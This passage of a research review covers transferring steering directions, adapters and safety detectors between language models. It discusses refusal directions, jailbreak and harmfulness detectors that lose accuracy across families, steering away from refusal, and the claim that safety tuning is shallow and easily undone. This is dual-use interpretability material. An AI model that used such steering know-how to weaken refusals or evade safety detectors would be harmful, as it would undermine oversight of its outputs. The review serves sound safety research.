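where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The map can still stretch some directions and shrink others. An orthogonal map can't, and fitting one takes the same Procrustes calculation that THESEUS uses for weight deltas.

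The choice also affects how a detector moves. A linear detector has a list of weights $w$ and gives a hidden state the score $w^{\top}h$. If $h_T=Ah_S$ and $A$ has an inverse, the scores stay the same only if

$$w_T=(A^{-1})^{\top}w_S$$

Suppose $A$ doubles the first of two coordinates. A steering direction of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but a detector with weights (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1). The donor's detector gives the state (3, 1) a score of 4, and the converted detector gives the corresponding recipient state, (6, 1), the same score. If $A$ is a rotation, the same map converts both directions and detectors. Sudakov and colleagues avoid inverting $A$ by mapping the new model's hidden states into the space of the model the detector came from and scoring them there.

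### How a flexible map can rebuild the recipient's own direction

A moved direction can work even if the donor's direction meant something else. Suppose an experimenter fits the map on the same harmful and harmless prompts that define the direction. Let $\bar h^{+}$ and $\bar h^{-}$ be the average hidden states on the two groups. If the map is accurate on average for each group, then

$$A\bar h_S^{+}+p=\bar h_T^{+},\qquad A\bar h_S^{-}+p=\bar h_T^{-},\qquad\text{so}\qquad Av_S=v_T$$

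The moved direction is exactly the one the experimenter could have computed in the recipient. It would steer the recipient just as well, but the donor might have contributed nothing. For example, if the donor tracks only the length of a prompt and the harmful prompts happen to be shorter, the map would turn the donor's direction for "short" into the recipient's direction for "harmful".

Bello and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both fitted the map on general text, which makes it less likely to construct the recipient's direction. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, warn about this problem and use a rotation instead, arguing that a rotation can't construct that direction. A rotation isn't a complete safeguard, because for any two directions of the same length, some rotation turns one into the other. But a single rotation can't match many unrelated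 directions at once, so testing it on unfamiliar kinds of prompts is informative.

Bosco and Srinivasan mapped a detector for harmful requests from Llama 3.1 8B, a transformer, to Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model. In a transformer, attention lets each token draw directly on earlier ones, while a state-space model carries a running summary of the text forward. They measured the detector's accuracy as AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

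| Test | Recipient's own detector | Rotated detector |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts matched for wording** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Average over eight held-out categories** | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Hardest held-out category** | 0.78 | 0.75 |

A detector that used only surface features scored 0.54 on the matched prompts, so wording alone doesn't explain the first row. The hardest category is the most useful because the recipient's own detector is far from perfect there, and the rotated detector is weak in nearly the same way. When Bosco and Srinivasan fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, pairing the donor's state on one prompt with the recipient's state on another, the rotated detector's score fell to 0.33, well below chance. A bad map can therefore reverse a detector's judgements as well as make them less reliable.

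The rotated detector was also useful when labelled examples from the recipient were scarce. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts, it caught 74.2% of harmful prompts from a new category, compared with 62.8% for a detector trained from scratch on the same few recipient examples. Its lead disappeared on familiar kinds of harm. The rotated detector also had the benefit of plentiful labels from the donor, which favours it in this comparison.

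In separate tests, the rotated direction also affected the recipient models' refusals, generally much more than a random direction did. The result at one site was inconclusive.

### Steering within a family

Bello and colleagues transferred three simple directions from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B: writing in capital letters, mentioning dogs and writing in French. When they steered the 9B model towards dogs, it continued an unrelated passage with a story about a dog-catcher. A transferred refusal direction had about the same effect as the recipient model's own, though they averaged only 15 responses at each strength. They also compared transferred directions with the recipient's own on multiple-choice questions about a model's attitudes, measuring the difference between the logits of the two answers. The effects of the two kinds of direction were highly correlated on most tasks.

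This is good evidence for a linear map between these two models, which share a tokenizer. Bello and colleagues' comparison of the models' features adds little. They predicted the 2B model's table of 16,384 autoencoder features from the 9B model's table and took a total error of about 114 as strong evidence of a linear relationship. But each row of the 9B table has 3,584 numbers, enough to fit about 22% of any table this long by chance. If every feature vector has length 1, as is common in such autoencoders, unrelated features would give an error of $128\sqrt{1-3584/16384}$, or about 113.

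Wang and colleagues moved something more complex than a fixed direction. They trained an adapter, a small add-on that reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and calculates a change to it. To use a donor's adapter, the recipient needs maps in both directions:

$$h_R\leftarrow h_R+C_{D\to R}\left(\Delta\left(C_{R\to D}(h_R)\right)\right)$$

where $C_{R\to D}$ converts the recipient's hidden state to the donor's space, $\Delta$ is the change that the adapter calculates and $C_{D\to R}$ converts the change back. The adapter can therefore respond differently to different prompts, unlike a single direction.

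Refusal adapters were trained on 10,000 harmful and harmless prompts disguised as jailbreaks, then exchanged between two instruction-tuned Llama models. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe response to 2,000 harmful prompts and how often it refused 221 harmless ones.

| Recipient | | Original | Own adapter | Other model's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | Unsafe responses | 36.9% | 28.6% | 20.4% |
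| | Harmless prompts refused | 1.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | Unsafe responses | 31.3% | 12.2% | 16.4% |
| | Harmless prompts refused | 3.2% | 8.6% | 14.5% |

The 3B model's adapter made the 8B model safer than the 8B model's own adapter did. But the transferred adapters also made both models refuse more harmless requests, so part of the effect may be a general tendency to refuse. Llama 3.2 3B also appears to have been made by pruning the 8B model, which would make this an easy case for transfer.

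Adapters trained on worked mathematical solutions also transferred within families. Recipient models reasoned for longer before answering and did better at multi-step arithmetic, although more of their responses broke the required format. Wang and colleagues report that both these adapters and the ones that reduce refusal were less effective when transferred between dissimilar architectures. Their measurements between families are for the refusal adapters, which tended to transfer better within a family.

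### Vectors learnt by reinforcement learning

Contrasting examples can reveal a direction that is unrelated to tuning. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) instead tuned models by training only steering vectors. They froze the original weights, added one trainable vector to the output of every layer and trained the vectors by reinforcement learning on mathematics. With Qwen2.5-Math 7B, this raised average accuracy on six tests from 14.3% to 42.9%, compared with 43.8% when they trained all the weights. The vectors are therefore a true tuning delta, and they produced nearly all the improvement that full training did.

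Sinii and colleagues then copied the vectors between models with a shared origin, without any map. The table shows the gain each recipient got from the other model's vectors as a share of the gain it got from its own.

| Models | Base to Instruct | Instruct to base |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5 1.5B** | 94% | 38% |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 55% | 36% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 74% | 28% |

Instruction tuning evidently leaves these models' coordinates similar enough for copying to help. Transfer to the base model was weaker in all three cases, perhaps because vectors trained on an Instruct model rely on behavior that only the Instruct model has. Transfer between related models can also fail. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math 7B gave the ordinary 7B base model 74% of its own gain but made the 7B Instruct model worse. The Math and Instruct models have both moved away from the base model, so transfer may again depend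 on how far apart two related models are.

Part of what such vectors do is very simple. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math 7B, it mostly made the model more likely to start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt produced about three-quarters of the vector's gain. The vectors they transferred covered every layer, so this effect may explain only a small part of the transfer result.

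### Detectors across families

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained safety detectors on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and used them on Mistral 7B. They fitted the map between the two models on unlabelled text, so they needed no labelled examples of toxic or harmful content for Mistral. The table gives AUROC scores, with a randomly initialized network as a control.

| Detector | Qwen2.5 7B (donor) | Mistral 7B | Random network |
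|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentiment** | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| **Toxicity** | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| **Moderation** | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| **Harmful content** | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| **Jailbreak attempts** | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Sentiment transferred almost perfectly, but the jailbreak detector lost most of its accuracy. It lost less within the Qwen family, where it scored 0.93 on both the 3B and 14B models. The control also shows that a little of the success on harmful content doesn't require a trained recipient.

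Lee and Kondor map only the hidden-state directions that at least one of their 11 detectors uses. The map ignores any change that leaves all 11 scores the same, which limits what can transfer. When they built a set of detectors without one for privacy violations, the restricted map carried a privacy detector to Mistral with a score of only 0.68, while a map of the entire hidden state reached 0.93.

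They count this in favour of the restricted map, because its calculation shows that privacy lies outside what the detectors cover. An unrestricted map gives no such warning and can make an unsupported detector look reliable. This is a reasonable concern for someone deploying a detector without labels to check it, but the unrestricted map was more accurate here.

Transferred detectors can influence behaviour without steering. Lee and Kondor had Mistral write eight responses to each prompt and used the transferred detectors to choose one. The chosen responses complied with 58.4% of harmful prompts, down from 73.8%. As in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, the second model is only used to select among responses that the recipient can already write.

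Results were weaker for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Sudakov and colleagues used one model's detector on another model's answers to trivia questions. Average scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.69, depending on the models' relative sizes. Matching layers by fixed relative depth gave 0.65 to 0.66, and the simpler maps from Wang and colleagues gave about 0.60. Better layer matching helps, but the detectors are still far from reliable.

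### Anchor prompts in place of a fitted map

*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* describes a direction by comparing it with a model's hidden states on 300 reference prompts, called anchors. The anchors come from standard language tests and are separate from the examples that define each behaviour. For each model $m$, the method records the last-token hidden state on every anchor, subtracts the average and scales each result to length 1. These make up the rows of a table $\hat A_m$. A direction from several donors then reaches a new model $r$ in two steps:

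$$c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m}\hat A_m\,v_m,\qquad v_r=\hat A_r^{\top}c$$

Here $n$ is the number of donors, $v_m$ is donor $m$'s direction scaled to length 1, and $c$ lists the average similarity between those directions and each anchor. If the entry in $c$ is 0.6 for a question about poisons and −0.2 for a cake recipe, the recipient's direction includes 0.6 times the recipient's own state for the poison question and −0.2 times its own state for the recipe. The method doesn't have to match tokens or hidden states of different sizes.

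The experiments covered ten behaviours in instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. Directions for the same behaviour had an average similarity of 0.79 among the first four families but only 0.19 between Gemma and the others. The 0.79 is probably somewhat high, because the researchers chose each model's layer to maximise this similarity. They appear to have made that choice using labelled examples from every model, including the one that later served as the unseen recipient.

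Detectors trained on the other families' anchor coordinates had an average AUROC of 0.95 on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, and 0.74 on Gemma. Some of these tests were easy. The toxicity test compared toxic online comments with news articles, so a detector could succeed by recognizing the type of text. Scores were lower for sentiment (0.88) and for telling anger from joy (0.77), two tests that each drew both classes from a single dataset. The refusal detector scored 0.95, but it distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it detects when a refusal is appropriate rather than whether the model will refuse.

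The steering test on Mistral is more directly relevant to behaviour. Raising the strength of the refusal direction from −5 to +5 increased the refusal rate by 22 percentage points on prompts like those used to define the direction, and by 43 and 46 points on two other sets of prompts. A random direction had almost no effect. The range includes steering away from refusal, so these figures are larger than the increase over Mistral's normal behaviour. In some settings, the transferred direction produced more refusals than one computed from Mistral itself. Steering towards mathematics changed the style of the answers without making them more accurate.

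### Sycophancy from Llama to Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each shared feature has one vector in Llama and another in Qwen. To map a Llama direction to Qwen, they found the shared features whose Llama vectors were most similar to it and averaged the corresponding Qwen vectors, giving more weight to closer matches.

They tested this with a direction for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. No single Llama feature matched the direction closely (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so the translation had to combine several. In their sample responses, the translated direction made Qwen3 8B sycophantic in much the same way as the original had made Llama. This is encouraging for transfer between families, but sample responses don't show how often or how strongly the direction works.

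The same study found features that don't seem to have a counterpart in the other model. Its crosscoder reserved 5% of its features for one model or the other. The Qwen features included one for agreement with Chinese government narratives, and the Llama features included one for American exceptionalism. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a separately trained linear map to move a sample of the reserved features to the other model, and an AI judge compared their effects in the two models. Many got the lowest possible similarity rating. A linear map can therefore work for a common behaviour such as sycophancy but fail for others.

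### Where transfer between families failed

*Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) tests whether hidden states can carry facts from one model to another. One model read a passage containing the answer to a question, and the other read the same passage with the answer blanked out. When both were copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B, copying the first model's hidden states into the second at the blank raised the second model's answer accuracy from 20% to 57%. When the first model was GPT-Neo 1.3B, none of the eight versions of the activation transfer beat the 20% baseline.

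The failure is consistent with the successful transfers of behaviour. Transferring a fact requires the recipient to recover one specific answer, which is more demanding than making a broad kind of response more likely, as a steering direction does. The models were also small and quite different, and Deng and colleagues injected the hidden states at the recipient's middle layers, so its later layers had to process them. They contrast this with StateBridge, an earlier method that successfully applied an orthogonal map to last-layer states from different models.

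They found a similar limit when related models shared the stored record of earlier tokens that attention reads. An adapter trained on records from the Qwen2.5 1.5B base model also worked with records from the Instruct version, but it gave no clear benefit with records from the code and mathematics versions. All four models have the same architecture and tokenizer.

Transfer involving Gemma was repeatedly weak in the experiments on behaviour. Gemma was the outlier in the anchor study, and pairs that included it had the lowest scores in Sudakov and colleagues' experiments, where their layer correspondences were also less clear. But Bello and colleagues had good results between two Gemma models, so Gemma models may resemble one another while differing from other families. These studies don't show whether the cause is architecture, training data or tokenizer. Given Gemma's results, success between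 Llama and Qwen is not strong evidence that a direction will transfer to other families.

### Whether alignment tuning itself has transferred

There is good evidence that detectors can be moved between model families, although their accuracy varies a lot by concept. There is less evidence for steering, but the anchor results on Mistral include a random control and are hard to explain without some transfer. Neither result shows that what the donor learned in alignment tuning transferred to the recipient.

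The main reason is that the recipients in the cross-family steering experiments had already been alignment-tuned. Mistral was an instruction-tuned model in the anchor study, and the Qwen3 8B that became sycophantic was a chat model. Before any intervention, Falcon-Mamba gave unsafe responses to only about 10% of Bosco and Srinivasan's harmful requests. A transferred refusal direction may simply strengthen a response that the recipient's own developer trained into it. In that case, the experiment shows that two tuned models represent refusal in compatible ways, possibly because their developers tuned them for similar purposes.

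The directions also don't isolate what tuning changed. To isolate that change and test whether it transfers, an experimenter would have to subtract the donor's base model from its tuned version, move the difference to an untuned recipient from another family, and compare the result with direct tuning. None of the cross-family experiments described here did this. Sinii and colleagues came closest, since their vectors came from tuning and some of their recipients were base models, but they transferred mathematical training between models of shared origin, which required no map.

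## Whether the transferred delta adds behaviour or brings out what the recipient already had

Suppose an untuned model starts refusing harmful requests after an experimenter adds a delta from another model. The delta may have supplied something the recipient lacked, or the recipient may already have been able to refuse, in which case a page of instructions or a few fixed opening words might have worked just as well. Under the selection view, the second explanation is more likely. If that view is right, a successful transfer may show only that the recipient could already produce the behaviour, and it is weaker evidence that the donor contributed anything specific.

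### Comparing the delta with a prompt

The obvious control is to give the same base model the best available prompt instead of the delta, with the same test and the same sampling settings. The gap closed can then start from the prompted score:

$$\text{gap closed beyond prompting}=\frac{S_{\text{with delta}}-S_{\text{best prompt}}}{S_{\text{tuned directly}}-S_{\text{best prompt}}}$$

The choice of baseline can change the result a lot. In Fei and colleagues' experiments, adding words from a small aligned model to Gemma 2 27B's output closed 93% of the gap to direct tuning, but only 72% when the gap was measured from the score with a fixed prompt.

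It is hard to define the best prompt. The experimenter has to fix it before seeing the test question, since a prompt that contains the answer can elicit almost anything. The search for a prompt should also be as thorough as the search for a delta, which experimenters usually try at many strengths and layers. And the prompt has to suit a base model, which may not follow instructions. Chawla and colleagues found that a written safety instruction lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on AdvBench from 17.5% to 15.6%, although a fixed refusal opening did slightly better than their transferred predictions. Anyone who tried only the instruction would have wrongly concluded that prompting can't make this model refuse.

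If prompting the untuned recipient produces the behaviour as well as the delta does, the recipient could already produce it. If the delta works better, it may have added something or brought out an ability that the prompt missed. Sampling many responses from the untuned recipient can help distinguish these cases. If one response in fifty already shows the behaviour, the delta has made a rare behaviour common.

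### How far prompting gets

The best-known case for prompting is URIAL, a method from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first measured how often tuning changes the next token. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 instructions, then checked how the base model ranked each chosen token given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The largest changes mostly involved words of style or caution, such as "However" and "cannot", and they became rarer later in the response.

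These percentages overstate how similar the two models are in use. The base model always predicts the next token from text that the chat model wrote, so its own choices never affect its later predictions. In a 250-token response, the remaining 7.8% is about 20 tokens, and one of them can determine whether the response is a refusal.

URIAL is meant to get the same effect with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, which contains general instructions and three fixed example exchanges. In one exchange, the assistant declines to help torture a friend who stole money and offers advice instead. OpenAI's models scored the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. The table shows the averages.

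| | Base model, plain template | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 7B** | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| **Llama 2 70B** | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| **Mistral 7B** | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

The prompt also raised Llama 2 7B's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29 with three examples and to 4.97 with eight, compared with 5.00 for the chat model. Lin and colleagues expected that coding, mathematics and interactive agents would still need tuning.

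Later tests were less favourable. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared URIAL with the developers' own tuned models on MT-Bench, which asks a question and then a follow-up. The tuned version did better on the opening question for seven of nine base models. The two exceptions, Llama 2 70B and the first Mistral 7B, had both been in the original study. On the follow-up, the tuned version always did better. These are four of the nine pairs, scored out of 10:

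| | Opening question, URIAL | Opening question, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 70B** | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| **Llama 3 70B** | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| **GPT-4** | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, the prompted score on the opening question barely changed, while the tuned score rose by 1.6 points. Meta's tuning had presumably improved, and a prompt written in 2023 could not produce the same gain.

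Some of the shortfall came from the prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested 100 further examples and kept the ones that raised the MT-Bench score most. On opening questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.25 without any examples, 6.95 with URIAL and 7.81 with URIAL plus three of the selected examples. URIAL therefore closed 35% of the gap to the tuned model, and the longer prompt closed 77%. The 77% is probably too high, because the examples were selected using the test's own questions. On AlpacaEval 2, the added examples raised the win rate only from 7.3% to between 8.2% and 8.6%. Examples with two turns raised the MT-Bench score on follow-up questions from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still a point below the tuned model.

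URIAL's examples seem to work largely by showing the model what a good answer looks like. Llama 3.1 8B still scored 6.83 when the examples contained only answers and no questions. Pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered the score to 5.69.

Even shorter prompts can be enough for some tasks. *Prefix Text as a Yarn* (2024) gives a base model the first few tokens of a translation and gets results comparable to those of a model with supervised tuning. Performance seems to jump at two tokens.

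A good prompt is a hard baseline to beat on tests of tone, format and ordinary refusals. A transferred delta that matches the tuned model on these tests may have done no more than a prompt such as URIAL could.

### Step-by-step reasoning from Qwen to Gemma and OLMo

*The Master Key Hypothesis* includes the comparison with a prompt. Balasubramanian and colleagues wanted to make base models reason step by step without asking them to. For transfer between families, the donor pair was a Qwen1.5 base model and its chat version. They averaged the difference between the pair's hidden states at the last token of a set of questions, which gave a direction $v_S$ at each layer, or used the main direction in which those differences varied. They then moved it to the recipient with

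$$v_T=V_T\,W^{\top}V_S^{\top}\,v_S$$

The columns of $V_S$ and $V_T$ are the strongest few directions in the donor's and recipient's hidden states, and $W$ is a small matrix fitted to convert one set into the other. At every layer, the method adds $v_T$ to the recipient's hidden state and rescales the result to the hidden state's original length.

The map is fitted on the two base models with the same prompt, so the fitting data contain no examples of the recipient reasoning step by step. This makes it harder for the map to rebuild the recipient's own direction, which is a risk with a flexible map.

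The table shows accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, with Qwen1.5 14B as the donor. The direct prompt asks for an answer, and the step-by-step prompt asks for reasoning first. The tuned models also received the step-by-step prompt.

| Recipient and test | Direct prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Direct prompt with transferred direction | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 9B**, GSM8K | 3.0% | 66.6% | 60.5% | 87.6% |
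| **Gemma 2 9B**, MATH | 3.5% | 26.4% | 24.2% | 43.5% |
| **Gemma 2 9B**, SVAMP | 21.0% | 79.3% | 76.7% | 85.3% |
| **OLMo 2 7B**, GSM8K | 10.0% | 53.8% | 51.6% | 79.4% |
| **OLMo 2 7B**, MATH | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.5% | 24.9% |
| **OLMo 2 7B**, SVAMP | 43.7% | 71.0% | 58.7% | 78.7% |

The direction gave Gemma almost no improvement over a step-by-step prompt. On GSM8K, it closed 68% of the gap between Gemma's direct-prompt score and the tuned version's score, while the step-by-step prompt closed 75%. The prompt did better in five of the table's six rows, and in the other the difference was 0.2 points.

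The result still supports the translation view, though it doesn't show that Qwen supplied the reasoning. A direction from Qwen had a large and specific effect on two base models from other developers. The experiment also comes closer to moving a tuned-minus-base difference into an untuned recipient than the cross-family steering experiments described earlier, although the two Qwen models appear to have differed in their prompts as well as their tuning.

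Balasubramanian and colleagues interpret it the same way. They expect transfer to work only if the recipient has enough capacity to represent the behaviour, and they compare their method to prompting, which can only bring out abilities a model already has. Their best evidence comes from transfers within the Gemma 2 family, where the transferred direction helped each model about as much as the step-by-step prompt did. Averaged over the three tests, the prompt improved the 9B model by 48 points and the direction improved it by 44. For the 2B model, both gains were about 2 points.

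Tuning did much more for the small model. Gemma 2 2B scores 13.3% on GSM8K with the step-by-step prompt and 9.5% with the transferred direction, but Google's tuned version scores 60.3%. Tuning either taught the model a good deal of arithmetic or brought out an ability that the prompt and the transferred direction could not. Either way, the transferred direction left out most of what tuning does.

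### Traits that appear early in pretraining

If a recipient already has a behaviour, some trace of it should be detectable before any tuning. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for such traces in 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. A persona vector is an activation direction for a character trait, and they studied four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Because base models don't reliably follow system prompts, they had the model continue a story about a character called Alex who showed the trait. They kept the continuations that a judge model found coherent and in character, averaged their hidden states, and subtracted the average for the opposite character.

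The method produced working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. The true starting point may be earlier, because the method needs a model that can already write coherent text. Vectors from these early checkpoints also steered the finished Instruct model, even though their cosine similarity to the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. The evil trait reached nearly full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found broadly similar results in Apertus 8B, which has different training data and a different tokenizer.

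So tuning doesn't have to create these directions, and another developer's base model probably has its own versions of them. If it does, a transferred sycophancy vector would act on something the recipient already had. This fits the persona selection model described earlier, in which later training brings out one of many characters learnt in pretraining.

The experiment is limited as evidence about alignment. All the transfers were within one model's training history, so the coordinates were shared and no map was needed. The four traits are also mostly ones that alignment tuning is meant to suppress, and DPO caused most of the drop in how strongly the vectors could make the model evil or sycophantic. It is easier to show that a base model can represent an evil character than that it already has a tuned model's judgement about which requests to refuse. The method also can't find a trait that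 no prompt elicits, because it starts from text in which a prompted model displays the trait.

### Steering works best where the model is already competent

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tests the link between steering and existing ability on 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. For each task, Nadaf subtracted the model's hidden states on plain prompts from those on prompts with 15 worked examples. The result is a function vector, which can make the model do the task without examples. Nadaf tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, always steering each model with its own vectors.

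Steering success correlated strongly with the model's unaided accuracy on the same task, at 0.72 to 0.87 depending on the model. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has. The correlation leaves between a quarter and a half of the variation unexplained, and an easy task could raise both steering success and unaided accuracy without one causing the other. Steering also raised average accuracy by 25 to 41 points, so unaided accuracy isn't a ceiling. But the task alone can't easily explain large differences between models on the same task. Steering towards hypernyms (naming the category a word belongs to) succeeded 90% of the time in the Gemma base model and 9% of the time in the Llama one.

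Instruction tuning made the models easier to steer, by 21 points on average for Llama, 9 for Gemma and 7 for Mistral. Nearly all the recipients in the cross-family steering results had already been tuned, so the same direction may work less well in a base model.

Inspecting the recipient's layers is not a reliable way to check whether it already has an ability, because this can miss abilities that a steering vector can use. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though Nadaf couldn't read the right answer from any layer by applying the model's own output layer to it. A small trained network could find the answer in five of these cases. In the other five, every method he tried for reading the answer failed.

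### The case that reliability is what tuning adds

However, a base model that can refuse a request can also comply with it, and it does whichever the preceding text makes more likely. Alignment tuning makes refusal the default, even when users write their own prompts and have no interest in setting the model up to behave well. If this is the main thing tuning contributes, showing that some prompt can make a base model refuse does not show that tuning adds nothing.

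Zhao and colleagues' experiments support this. With random sampling turned off and a penalty on repetition, the Mistral 7B v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on opening questions without examples in its prompt, close to the 7.00 it got with URIAL. Its score was very sensitive to the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. The tuned model did about equally well at every setting they tried.

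They also compared prompting and supervised tuning on the same single-turn examples. On opening questions, the two methods did about equally well for Mistral with up to 50 examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed at least 2,000 to catch up. Tuning produced a habit that carried over to follow-up questions, and the models got better at these with more examples. When prompted, the models imitated the examples narrowly, and adding more made them worse at follow-up questions, eventually worse than with no examples at all.

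Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how much easier tuning makes it to get good performance. They treated any prompt, dataset or add-on as a program and measured its length. A program of about 545 bytes raised the OLMo 3 32B base model's GSM8K score from under 30% to 72.2%. Prompts gave modest gains for very few bytes, but the best scores required small-scale tuning or trained add-ons. The OLMo 3 7B base model needed about 600 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, 67.6%. After its developers tuned the model, program length beyond about one kilobyte made little difference. That tuning included GSM8K's training problems, which probably explains part of the effect.

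A fair comparison between a delta and a prompt should therefore cover several sampling settings, later turns in a conversation and requests written to get around refusals. A delta that only matches the prompt on ordinary questions could still do better in these tests. The cross-family experiments described so far don't make this comparison. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since AlignBeam greatly increased refusals of plainly harmful requests but hardly changed refusals of disguised ones.

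### Gains that the tested prompts did not match

Two experiments come closest to showing that a transferred delta can do something prompting can't. In one, a logit shift transferred at the byte level from OLMo 2 1B to the Llama 3.1 8B base model added 21 points on GSM8K, even though the prompt already contained five worked examples.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* transferred a mathematical reasoning direction from Qwen3 4B to the Qwen3 14B base model. Every model received a step-by-step prompt, so any gain was beyond what the prompt alone achieved. Accuracy on AGIEval Math rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the tuned 14B model's 67.8%, and three other tests improved by 4 to 7 points. The tuned 14B model is a questionable comparison because it scored below the tuned 4B model, which reached 75.6%, perhaps because the researchers left out the chat template that both models were trained with.

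Both experiments used a fixed prompt, although the Qwen3 researchers tried several settings for the direction. The steered model began its solutions in fewer ways, often with "To solve the" or "Step 1". Sinii and colleagues found that adding the word "To" to the prompt reproduced about three-quarters of the gain from one of their mathematics vectors. A similar change to the prompt might reproduce much of the gain in Qwen3, and this would be easy to test.

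None of the transfer experiments discussed here shows that a delta produces a behaviour no prompt can elicit, and no experiment could, because nobody can try every prompt. A realistic test would be whether a delta applied to a base model from another family beats the best prompt or opening found with a similar amount of searching.

Two results show more clearly that direct tuning supplies behaviour a transferred delta doesn't. The Llama 2 chat shift left nearly half of the arithmetic gap at 70B. When Balasubramanian and colleagues moved a mathematical reasoning direction from Gemma 3 4B to the 12B base model, accuracy on AGIEval Math rose from 33.1% to at most 33.7%, while Google's tuned 12B model scores 76.7%.

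## Whether portability shows that alignment tuning is shallow

Researchers call alignment tuning "shallow" for at least four different reasons, and a delta from one model improving another is weak evidence for any of them. Such a transfer can seem to show that tuning changed very little, especially if tuning mostly selects a style, as *LIMA* hypothesizes, because a style should suit any capable model.

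### Four meanings of shallow

Tuning may change mainly the first few tokens of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measure this with the KL divergence between the tuned and untuned models at each position $k$ of a fixed response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$D_k=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\right)$$

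If $D_k$ is large for the first few tokens and close to zero afterwards, the tuning is shallow in this sense.

Tuning may also need only a few layers or parameters. An experimenter can test this by training a small part of the base model, or by copying one layer's hidden states into it from the tuned model, and measuring how much of the full tuning effect that reproduces.

Alignment tuning may also be shallow in the sense that it adds little information, even if it changes many weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure this information as the length of the shortest program that uses the pretrained model to reach a given score.

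Finally, further training may easily undo the tuning. The number of examples or training steps needed to return the behaviour to its untuned level measures how easily this happens.

A change can be shallow in one of these senses but not in another. Tuning a model to write only in capital letters changes its output at every token, but the change can be described in four words. Memorising a thousand random ten-digit phone numbers takes about 4 kilobytes of information, even if the model stores them all in one layer.

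### What a successful transfer implies

Suppose someone copies a model and shuffles the neurons in every layer of the copy, rearranging the connecting weights to match. The two models compute the same function, although their weights differ almost everywhere. The developer then trains the original on mathematical proofs until every layer has changed and it solves problems that it never could before. If $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are the shuffles on either side of a layer, the delta for the copy is

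$$\tau_{\text{copy}}=P_{\text{out}}\,\tau\,P_{\text{in}}^{\top}$$

Adding an alignment delta to an untuned copy of the original model gives the copy exactly the same outputs as the tuned original. This works because the two models share a representation, and it would work however large the delta was.

A very shallow change can also fail to transfer. Suppose tuning only adds 5 to the donor's logit for "Unfortunately" at the start of its response to a harmful request, which raises the word's probability from 1% to 60%. The recipient's tokenizer splits the word into "Un" and "fortunately". Matching tokens by spelling would give "Un" the donor's shift for "Un", which is zero, so the recipient would still write "Unfortunately" 1% of the time. Converting both models to bytes would fix this, so the failure came from matching tokens by spelling, not from the depth of the change.

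A shallow change can fail to transfer directly to another model. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues put part of Llama 2's alignment into its final linear layer, which converts hidden states into logits. They couldn't apply the new layer to another model because it works only with the hidden states it was fitted to, so they had to express the change in a more general form before transferring it.

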